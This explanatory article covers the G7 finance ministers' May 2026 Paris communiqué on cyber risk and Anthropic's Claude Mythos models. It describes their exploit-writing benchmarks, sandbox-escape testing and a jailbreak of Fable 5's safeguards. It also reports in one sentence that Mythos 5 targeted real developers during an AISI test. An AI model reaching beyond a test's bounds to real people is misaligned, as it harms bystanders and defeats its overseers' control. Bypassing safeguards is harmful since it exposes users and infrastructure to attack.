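# The G7 finance ministers' May 2026 Paris communiqué on cyber risks from frontier AI

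## What happened in Paris on 18 and 19 May 2026?

On 18 and 19 May 2026 the finance ministers and central bank governors of the Group of Seven (G7) met in Paris and agreed two joint statements, or communiqués. One has a paragraph on cyber risk to the financial system. There they gave extra work on artificial intelligence to the G7 Cyber Expert Group, which advises them on cybersecurity, "in light of the recent developments regarding frontier AI models". The best known of those developments came on 7 April, when the American company Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding flaws in software and that it had given the model only to selected organisations.

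### The G7 and its finance track

The members of the G7 are Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union also takes part. Six of these countries held the first summit at Rambouillet in France in 1975, after the first oil crisis, and Canada joined a year later. Russia belonged from 1998 to 2014, when the group was called the G8. The G7 has "no legal existence, permanent secretariat or official members", according to the French foreign ministry's *France's action in the G7* (2026). It therefore has no staff of its own and relies on the member governments to carry out its decisions.

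Sources differ on the EU's status in the G7. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, says in *What Does the G7 Do?* that the EU has been a full participant since 1981, while *About G7*, the introduction to an online archive of G7 and G20 documents, calls it an observer. The EU never holds the presidency.

The G7 presidency rotates each calendar year. France holds it in 2026, after Canada and before the United States. The presiding country hosts the meetings, pays for the work, chooses the priorities and decides which outsiders to invite. This gives it considerable influence over what members discuss, but much less over what they agree, because they usually decide by consensus. France divided the 2026 work into seven ministerial tracks (foreign affairs, development, trade, finance, digital affairs, the environment and home affairs), with almost 60 working groups beneath them.

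The finance track consists of the meetings of finance ministers and central bank governors, plus the expert groups that report to them. It is the oldest part of the G7, which began as a forum for economic and monetary questions. Because France, Germany and Italy share the euro, the president of the European Central Bank attends alongside their national governors. The European Commission's economics commissioner and the president of the Eurogroup, which is made up of euro-area finance ministers, join the ministers.

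Ministers' meetings help prepare for the annual summit of presidents and prime ministers. Experts in each track do technical work, ministers settle what they can, and the leaders' personal envoys (known as sherpas) negotiate the rest. The 2026 summit was due in the French lakeside town of Evian from 15 to 17 June, four weeks after the Paris meeting. Satsuki Katayama, Japan's finance minister, told reporters on 19 May that the finance meetings "play a central role in shaping the Leaders' Communiqué", according to the *Summary of the Joint Press Conference by Minister Katayama* (2026) from Japan's Financial Services Agency. The leaders may therefore strengthen, weaken or drop in June what finance ministers agreed in May.

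### How much a communiqué binds

Governments bargain over the individual phrases of a communiqué. Koch (2017), in *Have the G7 or G8 Leaders Ever Agreed Not to Issue a Communiqué?*, described leaders' declarations as carefully negotiated, often until a few hours before publication. Ministers' texts go through much the same process. Deccan Herald's *G7 diplomats reach deal on joint statement for ministers to approve* reports that drafts of an earlier ministers' statement had stressed the importance of a two-state solution for Israelis and Palestinians, but the final draft left the phrase out after Washington resisted. An omission from a G7 text can therefore be deliberate, though it is usually hard to tell from outside whether negotiators fought over a missing phrase or nobody proposed it.

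The communiqué has no legal force. Writing in the *Law Gazette* about the G8's 2007 Heiligendamm summit, Polly Botsford noted that its papers were full of pledges and commitments, none of which was law, but argued that the political pressure behind such texts can be more powerful than law. *G7 France*, a 2026 book on the Evian summit by researchers at the University of Toronto's G7 Research Group, describes such commitments as "politically binding" and counts 332 that G7 summits have made on digital technology, AI and quantum computing.

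The communiqué has no enforcement mechanism, although the researchers call it "politically binding". No court can hold a finance ministry to it, and a supervisor who wants a bank to repair its software faster must rely on national or European rules. The risk for a government that ignores the text is embarrassment in front of the other six members. CFR notes that critics complain the G7 often lacks follow-through.

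### The meeting and its agenda

Roland Lescure, France's finance minister, and François Villeroy de Galhau, governor of the Banque de France, co-chaired the meeting at the finance ministry in Paris. The ministry's press kit, *G7 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors Meeting* (2026), lists the expected participants, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent for the United States, Katayama for Japan and Chancellor Rachel Reeves for the United Kingdom. The central bankers on the list include Christine Lagarde of the European Central Bank and Philip Jefferson, vice chair of the US Federal Reserve. Andrew Bailey appears twice, as governor of the Bank of England and as chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 created to monitor risks to the global financial system. The list also includes the heads of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the World Bank and several other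 international organisations.

France had also invited two sets of countries from outside the G7. Brazil, India, Kenya and South Korea came as partner countries and had taken part in the background work. Ukraine, Syria, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates received invitations because the current crises affected them directly. (The report in Arab News' *G7 finance chiefs* (2026) has officials from three Gulf countries attending, one more than on the French list.)

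The war in the Middle East took up much of the discussion. The United States and Israel had attacked Iran in February, and the fighting had effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz to oil tankers from the Gulf (AFP, *EU denounces new US waiver of Russian oil sanctions*, BSS, 2026). Energy prices rose steeply, and investors who feared inflation sold government bonds. On the opening day, ministers were increasingly concerned about public debt and the bond market, according to *G7 finance chiefs seek to look through bond volatility* (Yamazaki, Martinez and Smout, 2026).

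France's main theme was trade imbalances, in which some countries persistently sell more abroad than they buy and others do the reverse. According to French finance ministry figures for 2025, China ran a current account surplus of 3.7% of its GDP and the United States a deficit of 3.6%. Critical minerals came next, especially the rare earths for which G7 industries depend on China. Lescure wanted a "common toolbox" against supply disruptions, which might include price floors, quotas or tariffs, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *G7 finance chiefs meet to seek common stance on unstable ground* (2026). The main challenges Lescure listed for journalists on the Monday included the war, trade imbalances, rare earths and development aid, but not cyber risk.

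Lescure called the talks "frank, sometimes difficult" (RTÉ, *France says G7 finance talks 'frank, sometimes difficult'*). During the meeting, the United States extended a waiver of sanctions on Russian oil, and the EU's economics commissioner, Valdis Dombrovskis, publicly criticised the move. In *G7 finance ministers urge action on economic imbalances, some point to China*, Martinez, Lawder and Thomas (2026) judged that the talks produced few concrete measures.

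The French finance ministry's press release of 18 May, *France's G7 Presidency* (2026), listed imbalances, partnerships with developing countries, and critical minerals as the three major priorities. It put cybersecurity in a separate group of current affairs, with Ukraine and the Middle East. The published programme had no session on cyber risk alone. A 90-minute session on the Monday afternoon was scheduled to cover it along with other financial stability issues, other new technologies and extreme weather.

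Within financial stability, though, the subject ranked high. Two of the press kit's three priority areas under that heading are the management of cyber crises and the response to the latest frontier AI models. In the kit, the ministry also described cyber risk as the financial sector's "number one operational risk". Ministers and governors may also have spent more time on the subject than the programme suggests. In a briefing that evening, published by Japan's FSA as *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki, Minister of Finance* (2026), Katayama said that they had discussed advanced AI "in depth" over a closed-door lunch, which the programme had reserved for imbalances. Katayama declined to say who had argued what, because the participants had agreed not to attribute remarks.

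### Two communiqués with the same date

The meeting produced the two joint statements France had hoped for. Both have the same title and are dated 19 May 2026, so they are easy to confuse, but their opening sentences differ.

The communiqué of the G7 members alone begins by stating that the ministers and governors met on 18 May. It contains the cyber paragraph, which is the twenty-first of 31, not counting an annex on development finance (G7, 2026). Earlier paragraphs cover Ukraine, critical minerals, small parcels from online shops, international tax, export credits, financial crime, extreme weather and lending outside the banking system. The cyber paragraph opens a part on new technologies in finance, which also covers quantum computing and cross-border payments. A separate paragraph in that part discusses AI's opportunities and risks within finance and its spread through the wider economy,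 but frontier models come up only under cybersecurity. The French Treasury hosts an official copy of the communiqué.

The other communiqué (G7, 2026) begins with the meeting of 19 May and the consultations with Brazil, India, Kenya and South Korea. Its nine paragraphs cover the world economy and trade imbalances and contain nothing on cyber risk. Much of the day's news coverage drew on this document, and RTÉ quoted it as "the final communique". Japan's finance ministry has an official copy, so a reader who finds it first could reasonably conclude that the ministers agreed nothing on cyber risk.

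Because of this split, the cyber paragraph commits only the G7 members, not the four partner countries. The communiqué from the partners' own session records only that they "welcomed the discussion".

Neither document contains the name Mythos or a June deadline, though people often associate both with the Paris text. Katayama mentioned the model by name in both press conferences, and on 18 May spoke of developing concrete measures by the Evian summit. News reports then combined these remarks with the communiqué. For example, Adnkronos' *G7 Finance Chiefs Worried over Impacts of Middle East Crisis* (2026) quotes the text on best practices and then moves directly to specific countermeasures before the summit.

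### The basic cyber terms

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model can lose the label as newer ones appear.

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker can use to make a program do something it should not. An exploit is working code or a procedure that uses the flaw. If a popular make of door lock opens when someone pushes in a bent hairpin at a certain angle, the lock's weak spot is the vulnerability, and the hairpin together with the knowledge of the right angle is the exploit. The flaw is a zero-day as long as the manufacturer does not know about it, or knows but has no fix ready.

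A patch is a software repair that the manufacturer sends to its customers. Customers have to install it, and until they do, attackers can still exploit the vulnerability on their systems. The patch window is the time between a vulnerability becoming known and its repair on the systems that have it. A published patch can even help attackers for a while, since anyone who compares the new code with the old can work out where the vulnerability was.

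Systemic risk is the risk that trouble in some firms or shared services disrupts the whole financial system. A break-in at one shop mainly hurts that shop, but if all the banks in a town use the same lock or keep their cash in one vault, one thief with a hairpin can stop the whole town from paying its bills.

### Timeline, April to October 2026

The dates of the finance meetings up to September follow the French finance ministry's calendar, which it published in May.

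- 7 April: Anthropic discloses Claude Mythos Preview and, through a programme named Project Glasswing, gives selected organisations access to secure their software.
- 15 April: G7 finance ministers and governors meet in Washington, beside the spring meetings of the IMF and World Bank.
- 12 May: Katayama reports Bessent's agreement that allies should respond to AI cyber threats in concert, in an earlier *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki, Minister of Finance* (2026) from Japan's FSA.
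- 18 May: The Paris meeting opens, and the G7 Cyber Expert Group concludes an exercise in coordinating across borders.
- 19 May: The Paris meeting ends, and the G7 publishes both communiqués.
- 15 to 17 June: G7 leaders meet in Evian and issue several separate statements, with no final joint communiqué.
- 31 July: Canada's central bank announces the May exercise in the Bank of Canada's *G7 2026 Cross-Border Coordination Exercise (CBCE)* (2026).
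- 31 August to 1 September: Scheduled dates of a G7 finance meeting in the United States, beside a meeting of G20 ministers.
- 15 October: G7 finance ministers and governors meet in Bangkok.
- 16 October: Katayama says that the G7 intends to hold tabletop exercises (rehearsals in which officials talk through a simulated crisis) on AI risks, according to EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026).

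## What could Claude Mythos do, and how strong is the evidence?

Anthropic published three documents about Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026: an announcement, a technical write-up by its security researchers, and a system card, the company's long report on how it tested the model. They describe a general-purpose model much better than its predecessors at finding software flaws and writing exploits for them. Outside tests have since confirmed a large improvement in exploit writing. It is less clear how much better the model was at finding flaws, because Anthropic and its partners also began spending far more on the search.

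### What Anthropic disclosed on 7 April

Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the model found thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security and used to run firewalls and other critical equipment. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many programs use to play video. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching the problem.

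Most of the other flaws stayed secret. Over 99% of them had no patch yet, according to the technical write-up, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), so publishing details would have helped attackers. Anthropic instead published cryptographic hashes, a kind of digital fingerprint, of some of its unpublished reports. A hash shows that the company held a particular file on 7 April, but not that the file describes a real flaw, so in April outsiders had to take the headline number largely on trust.

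The 99% figure also partly reflects a delay at Anthropic, whose contractors check the most serious reports by hand before anyone sends them to the software's maintainers. Many maintainers could not have started on a repair, so the figure is not a measure of how slowly the software industry repairs things.

Anthropic had not trained the model specifically to hack. Carlini and colleagues attribute the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and the ability to work without supervision. If that is right, any general model improved in the same ways will probably gain similar hacking skills, even if its developer doesn't intend it. Users with little expertise could also draw on the skill. Anthropic engineers without security training asked the model in the evening to find a flaw that would let them run code on another machine, and had a complete, working exploit the next morning.

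Anthropic decided not to make the model generally available, largely because of these abilities. Its *System Card* (2026) states in a footnote that the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for dangerous capabilities, did not require this decision. A competitor with a similar model could decide differently.

Instead of releasing the model generally, Anthropic set up Project Glasswing to let defenders repair the most important software before attackers get models of similar strength. It named eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and a single bank, JPMorganChase, and gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The exclusion of some governments and banks became a separate dispute. Participants may use the model only for cybersecurity work. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits,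 $4 million in donations to open-source security groups, and a public report on the results within 90 days. It monitors how partners use the model but does not block risky requests, because defenders testing a system often need to do exactly what an attacker would.

### How the model finds a flaw, and why exploiting it is harder

A language model by itself only produces text. To make it an agent, developers connect it to tools so that it can open files, run programs and read the results before choosing its next step. Carlini and colleagues put the model in a sealed-off computing environment with a piece of software and its source code, and asked it, in roughly one paragraph, to find a vulnerability. The model reads the code and produces a hypothesis about where the program might mishandle unusual input. It then runs the program to test the hypothesis, and usually has to revise it and try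 again. At the end it reports either that it found no flaw or that it found one, with a demonstration.

Much of the model's power comes from running it many times. It first rates every file in a project from 1 to 5 by how likely the file is to contain an interesting flaw. Many copies then work in parallel on different files, starting with the most promising, and another copy reviews their reports and discards the trivial ones. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings besides the 27-year-old flaw. The run that found that flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

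Most of the published examples are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't. Anthropic's researchers preferred these partly because a standard tool can detect them reliably, which exposes any false reports from the model. The examples are weaker evidence of the model's ability to find logic errors, which no such tool can confirm.

Finding a flaw does not by itself give an attacker control of a program. Modern software has several layers of defence, so an attacker often has to combine multiple flaws to gain any real control. In some of the write-up's cases, the model found a flaw but did not turn it into a working exploit. The researchers thought the flaw it found in FFmpeg would be difficult to exploit. The model also found a flaw in a virtual machine monitor, the software that keeps a cloud provider's customers apart, but could not produce a working exploit for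 it.

An attacker can also write an exploit for a known flaw whose patch is out but not yet installed everywhere. Mythos Preview wrote such exploits without human help, starting from a flaw's public reference number and a pointer to the relevant code change. One exploit, which gave an ordinary user full control of a Linux machine, took less than a day and cost under $2,000. The same work has historically taken a skilled researcher days to weeks per flaw. The jump in exploit writing would therefore be a problem for anyone who installs patches slowly, even if the model had never found a new flaw.

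### The benchmark results

The comparison with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best model before Mythos, comes from five main tests. Anthropic built two of them, and outside researchers built the other three, including two new academic benchmarks, ExploitBench and ExploitGym. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported results for both benchmarks on 22 May, three days after the Paris meeting.

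| Test | Task | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Reproduce 1,507 known flaws from a description | 67% | 83% |
| Firefox 147 | Write working exploits, starting from known crashes | 2 | 181 |
| OSS-Fuzz | Take full control of a program, from about 7,000 entry points | 0 | 10 |
| ExploitBench | Run code of the attacker's choice, using 41 known flaws | 0 | 21 |
| ExploitGym | Run unauthorised code, using 898 known flaws | 15 | 157 |

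The gap is modest on CyberGym, where a crash is enough, and very large on the tests that require control of the program. (A sixth test, Cybench, no longer tells anyone much, because Mythos Preview solved every challenge on every attempt.)

The Firefox figures have circulated most widely, but they need qualification. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview crashes that Opus 4.6 had already found, sorted into 50 groups, and asked it to gain enough control to copy a secret file. The test version of the browser lacked several defences, including the sandbox, which confines damage from a malicious web page. According to the system card, nearly every successful attempt relied on the same two flaws, so the 181 exploits are not 181 different ways into Firefox. When Anthropic removed those two flaws and ran the test again, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models. Across both versions of the test,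 it used four distinct flaws, while Opus 4.6 used one.

ExploitBench answers part of this objection. Its 41 flaws come from V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome and many other programs, and the engine's sandbox stays switched on. A program checks the results, with no human or AI judge. Anthropic ran its own models on the test, but the academics who created the benchmark verified the results and the transcripts. ExploitGym covers far more software, but it allows two hours per flaw and its main test switches the defences off. A perfect score is impossible because not every flaw can lead to control. ExploitGym estimates that 60% to 70% can, which would mean that Mythos Preview exploited about a quarter of those within the time limit.

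### Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, ran its own tests of Mythos Preview. It first used capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a target to retrieve hidden text. On expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

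Such challenges test single skills, so AISI also built a simulated attack on a company network, called "The Last Ones". It has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. AISI expected higher scores with a larger computing budget, because the model was still making progress when it reached the limit.

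The simulation was easier than a real attack because the model started with access to the network, nobody was defending the network, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. AISI concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended company systems on its own, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones, which is the most important question for a large bank. In another outside test described in the system card, the model found no new way out of a properly configured sandbox with up-to-date patches, which is somewhat encouraging.

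In the first round, Mythos Preview failed to complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which models an industrial control system. AISI later received a newer version of the model under the same name. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that this version finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, roughly double the earlier result, and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10.

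AISI also tracks the length of the tasks a model can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. In February it estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were both well above that trend. It is hard to establish how far above, because the test suite has only six tasks longer than eight hours and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

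### The dispute over hype

Some people doubted Anthropic's account from the start. Gary Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quoted a critic who suspected hype because Anthropic claimed to have a powerful model that outsiders couldn't evaluate, and the test conditions and the role of humans were unclear. The complaint was fair in early April, but it is much weaker now that AISI has tested the model independently and the ExploitBench researchers have checked its transcripts.

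Another objection is that Mythos may never have been so exceptional if a rival could match it within weeks and be released without causing a wave of attacks. This objection grew out of AISI's tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, published on 30 April, about three weeks after the Mythos announcement. GPT-5.5 finished the simulation "The Last Ones" in 2 of 10 attempts (AISI later gave it 3 of 10). On expert-level challenges it was slightly ahead of Mythos, at 71.4% to 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that the defenders' promised head start was disappearing faster than expected.

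Rob Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, put the chance that they had been at 50/50, but questioned whether the benchmarks sceptics cited measured the right things. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz took a middle position in *Claude Mythos #3*. He argued that Mythos was about as capable as one would expect a larger model to be by then, but that it had crossed a threshold at which hacking skills become frightening. On this view, even a model that doesn't surprise forecasters can be a problem for everyone who runs old software.

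The most careful review of the public evidence is *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, by the AI research group Epoch AI, dated 11 June 2026. It reaches different conclusions about exploit writing and flaw finding.

To compare models on exploits, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into a single index and plotted models' scores over time. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). According to the review, the two had looked equal because some early comparisons used a weaker, unfinished version of Mythos Preview, and others used tests on which both models scored too close to the maximum for a real difference to show clearly.

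The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities made public was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. That looks like the effect of a much better model. But Glasswing had also brought up to $100 million in credits, and a large enough increase in spending on older models might have produced a similar rise. Epoch AI cites the security startup AISLE, which claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. (Recognising a flaw is easier than searching a large codebase for one nobody knows about, so this doesn't show that the small models would have found them.)

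Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw in curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. curl is one of the most heavily audited codebases in the world, and its maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners on it. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was more advanced at finding issues than earlier tools, but a single project that had already had so much scrutiny can't show whether that is true in general. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, though the model found no new classes of flaw.

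Epoch AI thinks that Mythos Preview is very good at finding flaws, but that earlier models were too. Its practical advantage may be that it saves human reviewers time, because it raises fewer false alarms and rates severity more accurately.

Anthropic's later figures on how well the model assesses flaws are good, but weaker than its first ones. In April, its contractors had agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's update of 22 May, covers a much larger sample from more than 1,000 open-source projects. Reviewers had examined 1,752 flaws that the model rated high or critical. They found that 90.6% were real but confirmed only 62.4% as high or critical, so exact agreement in this sample cannot have been above 62.4%. The model is still useful if nine in ten of its serious warnings are real. The update also reports that Anthropic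 and its partners have found more than 10,000 serious flaws in total.

### From Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.2

On 2 June Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. The company wrote in its announcement, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), that it had yet to develop safeguards robust enough for a general release. It went ahead with a general release on 9 June.

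The public version, Claude Fable 5, shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which went only to selected partners, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains*. The two differ in their safeguards. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that when a user asks Fable 5 about certain subjects, including cybersecurity and biology, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient.

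A dispute over how well the safeguards work began within days. On 12 June the US government barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off for every customer to comply. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said it understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a trick for getting around a model's safeguards. It argued that the trick was narrow and had exposed only minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. It said testers had spent thousands of hours without finding a method that unlocked the model's hacking skills broadly, but conceded that someone would probably find one eventually. Fortune (2026) reported that global access to Fable 5 returned about two weeks later.

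Later models improved on Mythos Preview, though by smaller steps. On CyScenarioBench, a private test of complete simulated attacks, Mythos 5 scored 36.7% and Mythos Preview 29.2%, according to figures collected by Epoch AI. Mythos 5.1 matched or exceeded Mythos 5 across Anthropic's internal cyber tests. Mythos 5.2 is the latest model in the class. Testing such models has also become riskier. During an AISI exercise, Mythos 5 targeted real software developers, though AISI found no resulting harm, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Since 6 October, Anthropic has offered security professionals three tiers of access to its strongest models, and Glasswing members have moved into one of them.

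### What this means for a policy prompted by one model

When the G7 ministers met in Paris, they had Anthropic's claims, AISI's first results and the early comparisons with GPT-5.5. The ExploitBench and ExploitGym results, the figures on repairs and Epoch AI's review came later. This later evidence mostly supports the ministers' concern, but it also suggests that a policy about Mythos alone would soon have been out of date. GPT-5.5 was already close to Mythos on several tests, and a newer version of Mythos Preview had changed AISI's results. The communiqué's reference to "frontier AI models" therefore fits the evidence better than the headlines, which named only Mythos. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a paper from the think tank the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, makes much the same point and urges policymakers to treat the accelerating trend, along with Mythos, as the security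 risk.

Holding back one model gives defenders some time, probably months. Epoch AI's central estimates put Mythos Preview roughly four months ahead of GPT-5.5 at writing exploits, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. On 2 June Anthropic said it expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, a period that began only this December and ends in June 2027. Some of those companies could release their models without safeguards. The risk is greatest with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because the developer can't take them back or watch how people use them. AISLE's claim suggests that such models are not as far behind at recognising flaws as the Glasswing announcement implied, but it doesn't show how far they lag at writing exploits, where Mythos Preview stood out most.

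Fixing the flaws is slower than finding them. By 22 May Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75. The May update gives some innocent reasons for the low number, including that the industry's usual 90-day repair period had not yet run out and that maintainers issue some patches without announcing them. It also acknowledges that maintainers were overloaded and that some had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Whichever company's model finds the flaws, having more people to check reports and write patches would help, as would faster installation by the banks and other firms that use the software.

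## Why would better vulnerability finding threaten the whole financial system?

Banks run much of the same software and depend on a few suppliers, so one flaw can expose many of them at once. A model that quickly finds flaws and writes exploits for them leaves those banks less time for repairs. *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, a note by IMF staff (Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, 2026), argues that the scale of possible attacks, more than any new type of attack, is the main danger to financial stability.

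The threat to the whole system is so far mostly hypothetical. In 2024 the IMF judged that cyber incidents had "thus far" not been systemic, according to the World Economic Forum's *Global financial stability at risk due to cyber threats, IMF warns* (2024). The attacks on South Korean banks in October 2026 exposed customers' data, but regulators have not reported that payments stopped.

### From a software flaw to blocked payments

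Banks, exchanges and payment systems use the same operating systems, open-source components, cloud services and messaging networks. If 100 banks run the same faulty program on their own machines, an attacker with an exploit still has to break into each bank separately. AI makes that easier because many copies of an agent can attack different banks in parallel. If the 100 banks rent their computing from the same cloud provider, one successful attack on the provider may be enough to affect them all.

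This has already happened on a small scale. In 2023 criminals attacked one cloud IT provider with ransomware, which locks up data until the victim pays, and caused simultaneous outages at 60 US credit unions (IMF's *Rising cyber threats pose serious concerns for financial stability* (2024)). Credit unions are small, member-owned lenders, so the outages hardly affected the wider system. The OECD thinks cyber risk in finance increasingly spreads mainly through supply chains, as attackers go after smaller suppliers to reach the firms they serve. An outage does the most damage where customers have no alternative provider. The IMF gives payment services and custody banking, the safekeeping of other investors' securities, as examples.

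A bank often can't repair a flaw on the day a patch comes out. Staff first have to find every system that contains the faulty component, which is hard when the bank's software has built up over decades. They then test the patch, because a bad update can itself stop payments, and wait for a time when they can restart the system. For some old systems no patch will ever come, since the manufacturer has ended its support. (Britain's FCA and its fellow authorities specifically mention such systems in their advice on frontier AI.)

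Obscurity used to give old code some protection, because few attackers could read the programming languages it was written in. Adrian and colleagues point out that advanced models can find flaws in such code too. They also think that AI is less effective against custom-built software, so an old system isn't necessarily an easy target.

Sometimes the only alternative to a quick repair is to switch the system off. On 22 October 2026, security agencies urged organisations to install updates immediately or take systems offline, while central banks monitored the threat (Morina, 2026, *Central banks monitoring global cyber security threat*). An online shop can close for a day without much harm to anyone else, but taking a payment system offline to avoid an attack causes some of the same disruption as the attack would have.

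Blocked payments can then spread the trouble to banks with no technical problem. Suppose an attack takes Bank B offline on a morning when Bank A expects €500 million from it by noon and plans to use the money to pay Bank C. Bank A's computers work and it has made no loss, but it now has to borrow elsewhere or make C wait. Other lenders will usually cover the gap if only one bank is offline, but if 30 are, they may prefer to keep their cash because they can't tell who will be next.

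Adrian and colleagues cite two technical failures, neither caused by an attack, that disrupted core markets: an outage of the euro area's TARGET payment services in February 2025 and a problem in 2023 at CHAPS, the Bank of England's system for large payments.

Depositors and lenders may also lose confidence. Customers can find it hard to tell whether a bank's computers have failed or it has run out of money, so some will withdraw their deposits once they can. Extreme losses from a cyber incident could "trigger funding strains, raise solvency concerns, and disrupt broader markets", according to the IMF's *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks*. A financial crisis that starts this way may continue even after the software is repaired.

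No single bank has enough reason to prevent all this. When a bank decides whether to pay for a backup supplier, it weighs the cost against its own possible losses, but not Bank C's. The IMF made this argument for public intervention in 2024, before Mythos, and it is the main reason the subject belongs with finance ministers as well as banks' own security departments.

### A worked example with 100 banks

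The effect of a shared supplier is easy to underestimate because the average number of failures can stay the same. Suppose 100 banks each have an illustrative 1% chance of a serious outage in a given year.

If the banks fail independently of one another, the chance that exactly *k* of them fail is C(100, *k*) × 0.01^*k* × 0.99^(100−*k*), where C(100, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* banks out of 100. Adding this up from *k* = 10 to *k* = 100 gives the chance that at least 10 fail, which is about 0.000000076, or once in 13 million years.

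Now assume that all 100 banks depend on one component, which has a 1% chance of failing in a year, and that nothing else can go wrong.

| | Banks fail independently | All depend on one component |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures per year | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that no bank fails | 36.6% | 99% |
| Chance that 1 to 9 banks fail | 63.4% | 0% |
| Chance that 10 or more fail | 0.0000076% | 1% |

With the shared component, most years look better because no bank fails in 99 years out of 100. But about once a century, all 100 banks fail together. A supervisor who looked only at the average number of failures, or at a few quiet years, would see no problem.

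Even partial dependence makes joint failures much more likely. If only 20 of the 100 banks use the component and the rest fail independently, ten or more banks still fail together about once a century, roughly 130,000 times as often as if all 100 failed independently.

Sharing a safer component reduces expected failures but still makes many banks far more likely to fail together. Large cloud providers generally have better security teams than a small bank, so the component's chance of failing in a given year might be 0.1% instead of 1%. Expected failures would then fall to a tenth, but all 100 banks would fail together about once in a thousand years. With separate components, ten or more would fail in the same year only about once in 13 million years.

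Real banks are somewhere between these cases. They run different versions of the same software, configure it differently and have backups of varying quality, so one flaw would rarely stop all of them. Better vulnerability finding moves the system closer to the case in the right-hand column, because attackers can find a flaw in a common component sooner and try it on more banks before anyone repairs it.

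### How faster exploitation lengthens exposure

A bank is in real danger during the part of the patch window in which attackers already have a working exploit:

exposure = patch window − time attackers need to write an exploit

Suppose a bank takes 30 days to install a patch and attackers need 25 days to write an exploit, so the bank is exposed for 5 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to 1 day, the bank is exposed for 29 days, nearly six times as long, even though it patches as fast as before. With 20 serious flaws a year, its total exposure rises from 100 days to 580, counting each flaw separately. If better tools also double the number of flaws found, the total rises to 1,160 days.

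To get back to 5 days of exposure per flaw, the bank would have to install patches within 6 days instead of 30. The one-day assumption is plausible, since Mythos Preview wrote one exploit from a published patch in less than a day.

If the chance of a break-in grows in proportion to exposure, the shared component in the previous example would see its annual chance of failing rise from 1% to nearly 6%, or about once in 17 years. This is a crude calculation, because attackers don't go after every flaw and an exploit doesn't always get through a bank's other defences. But it shows why a bank that keeps patching at the same reasonable speed can become much less safe.

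The formula doesn't fit zero-days. If attackers start exploiting a flaw 10 days before disclosure and the bank then takes 30 days to patch it, the bank is exposed for 40 days. Even if it had installed the patch within an hour of disclosure, it would have been exposed for the first 10.

### The warnings from the FSB and the IMF

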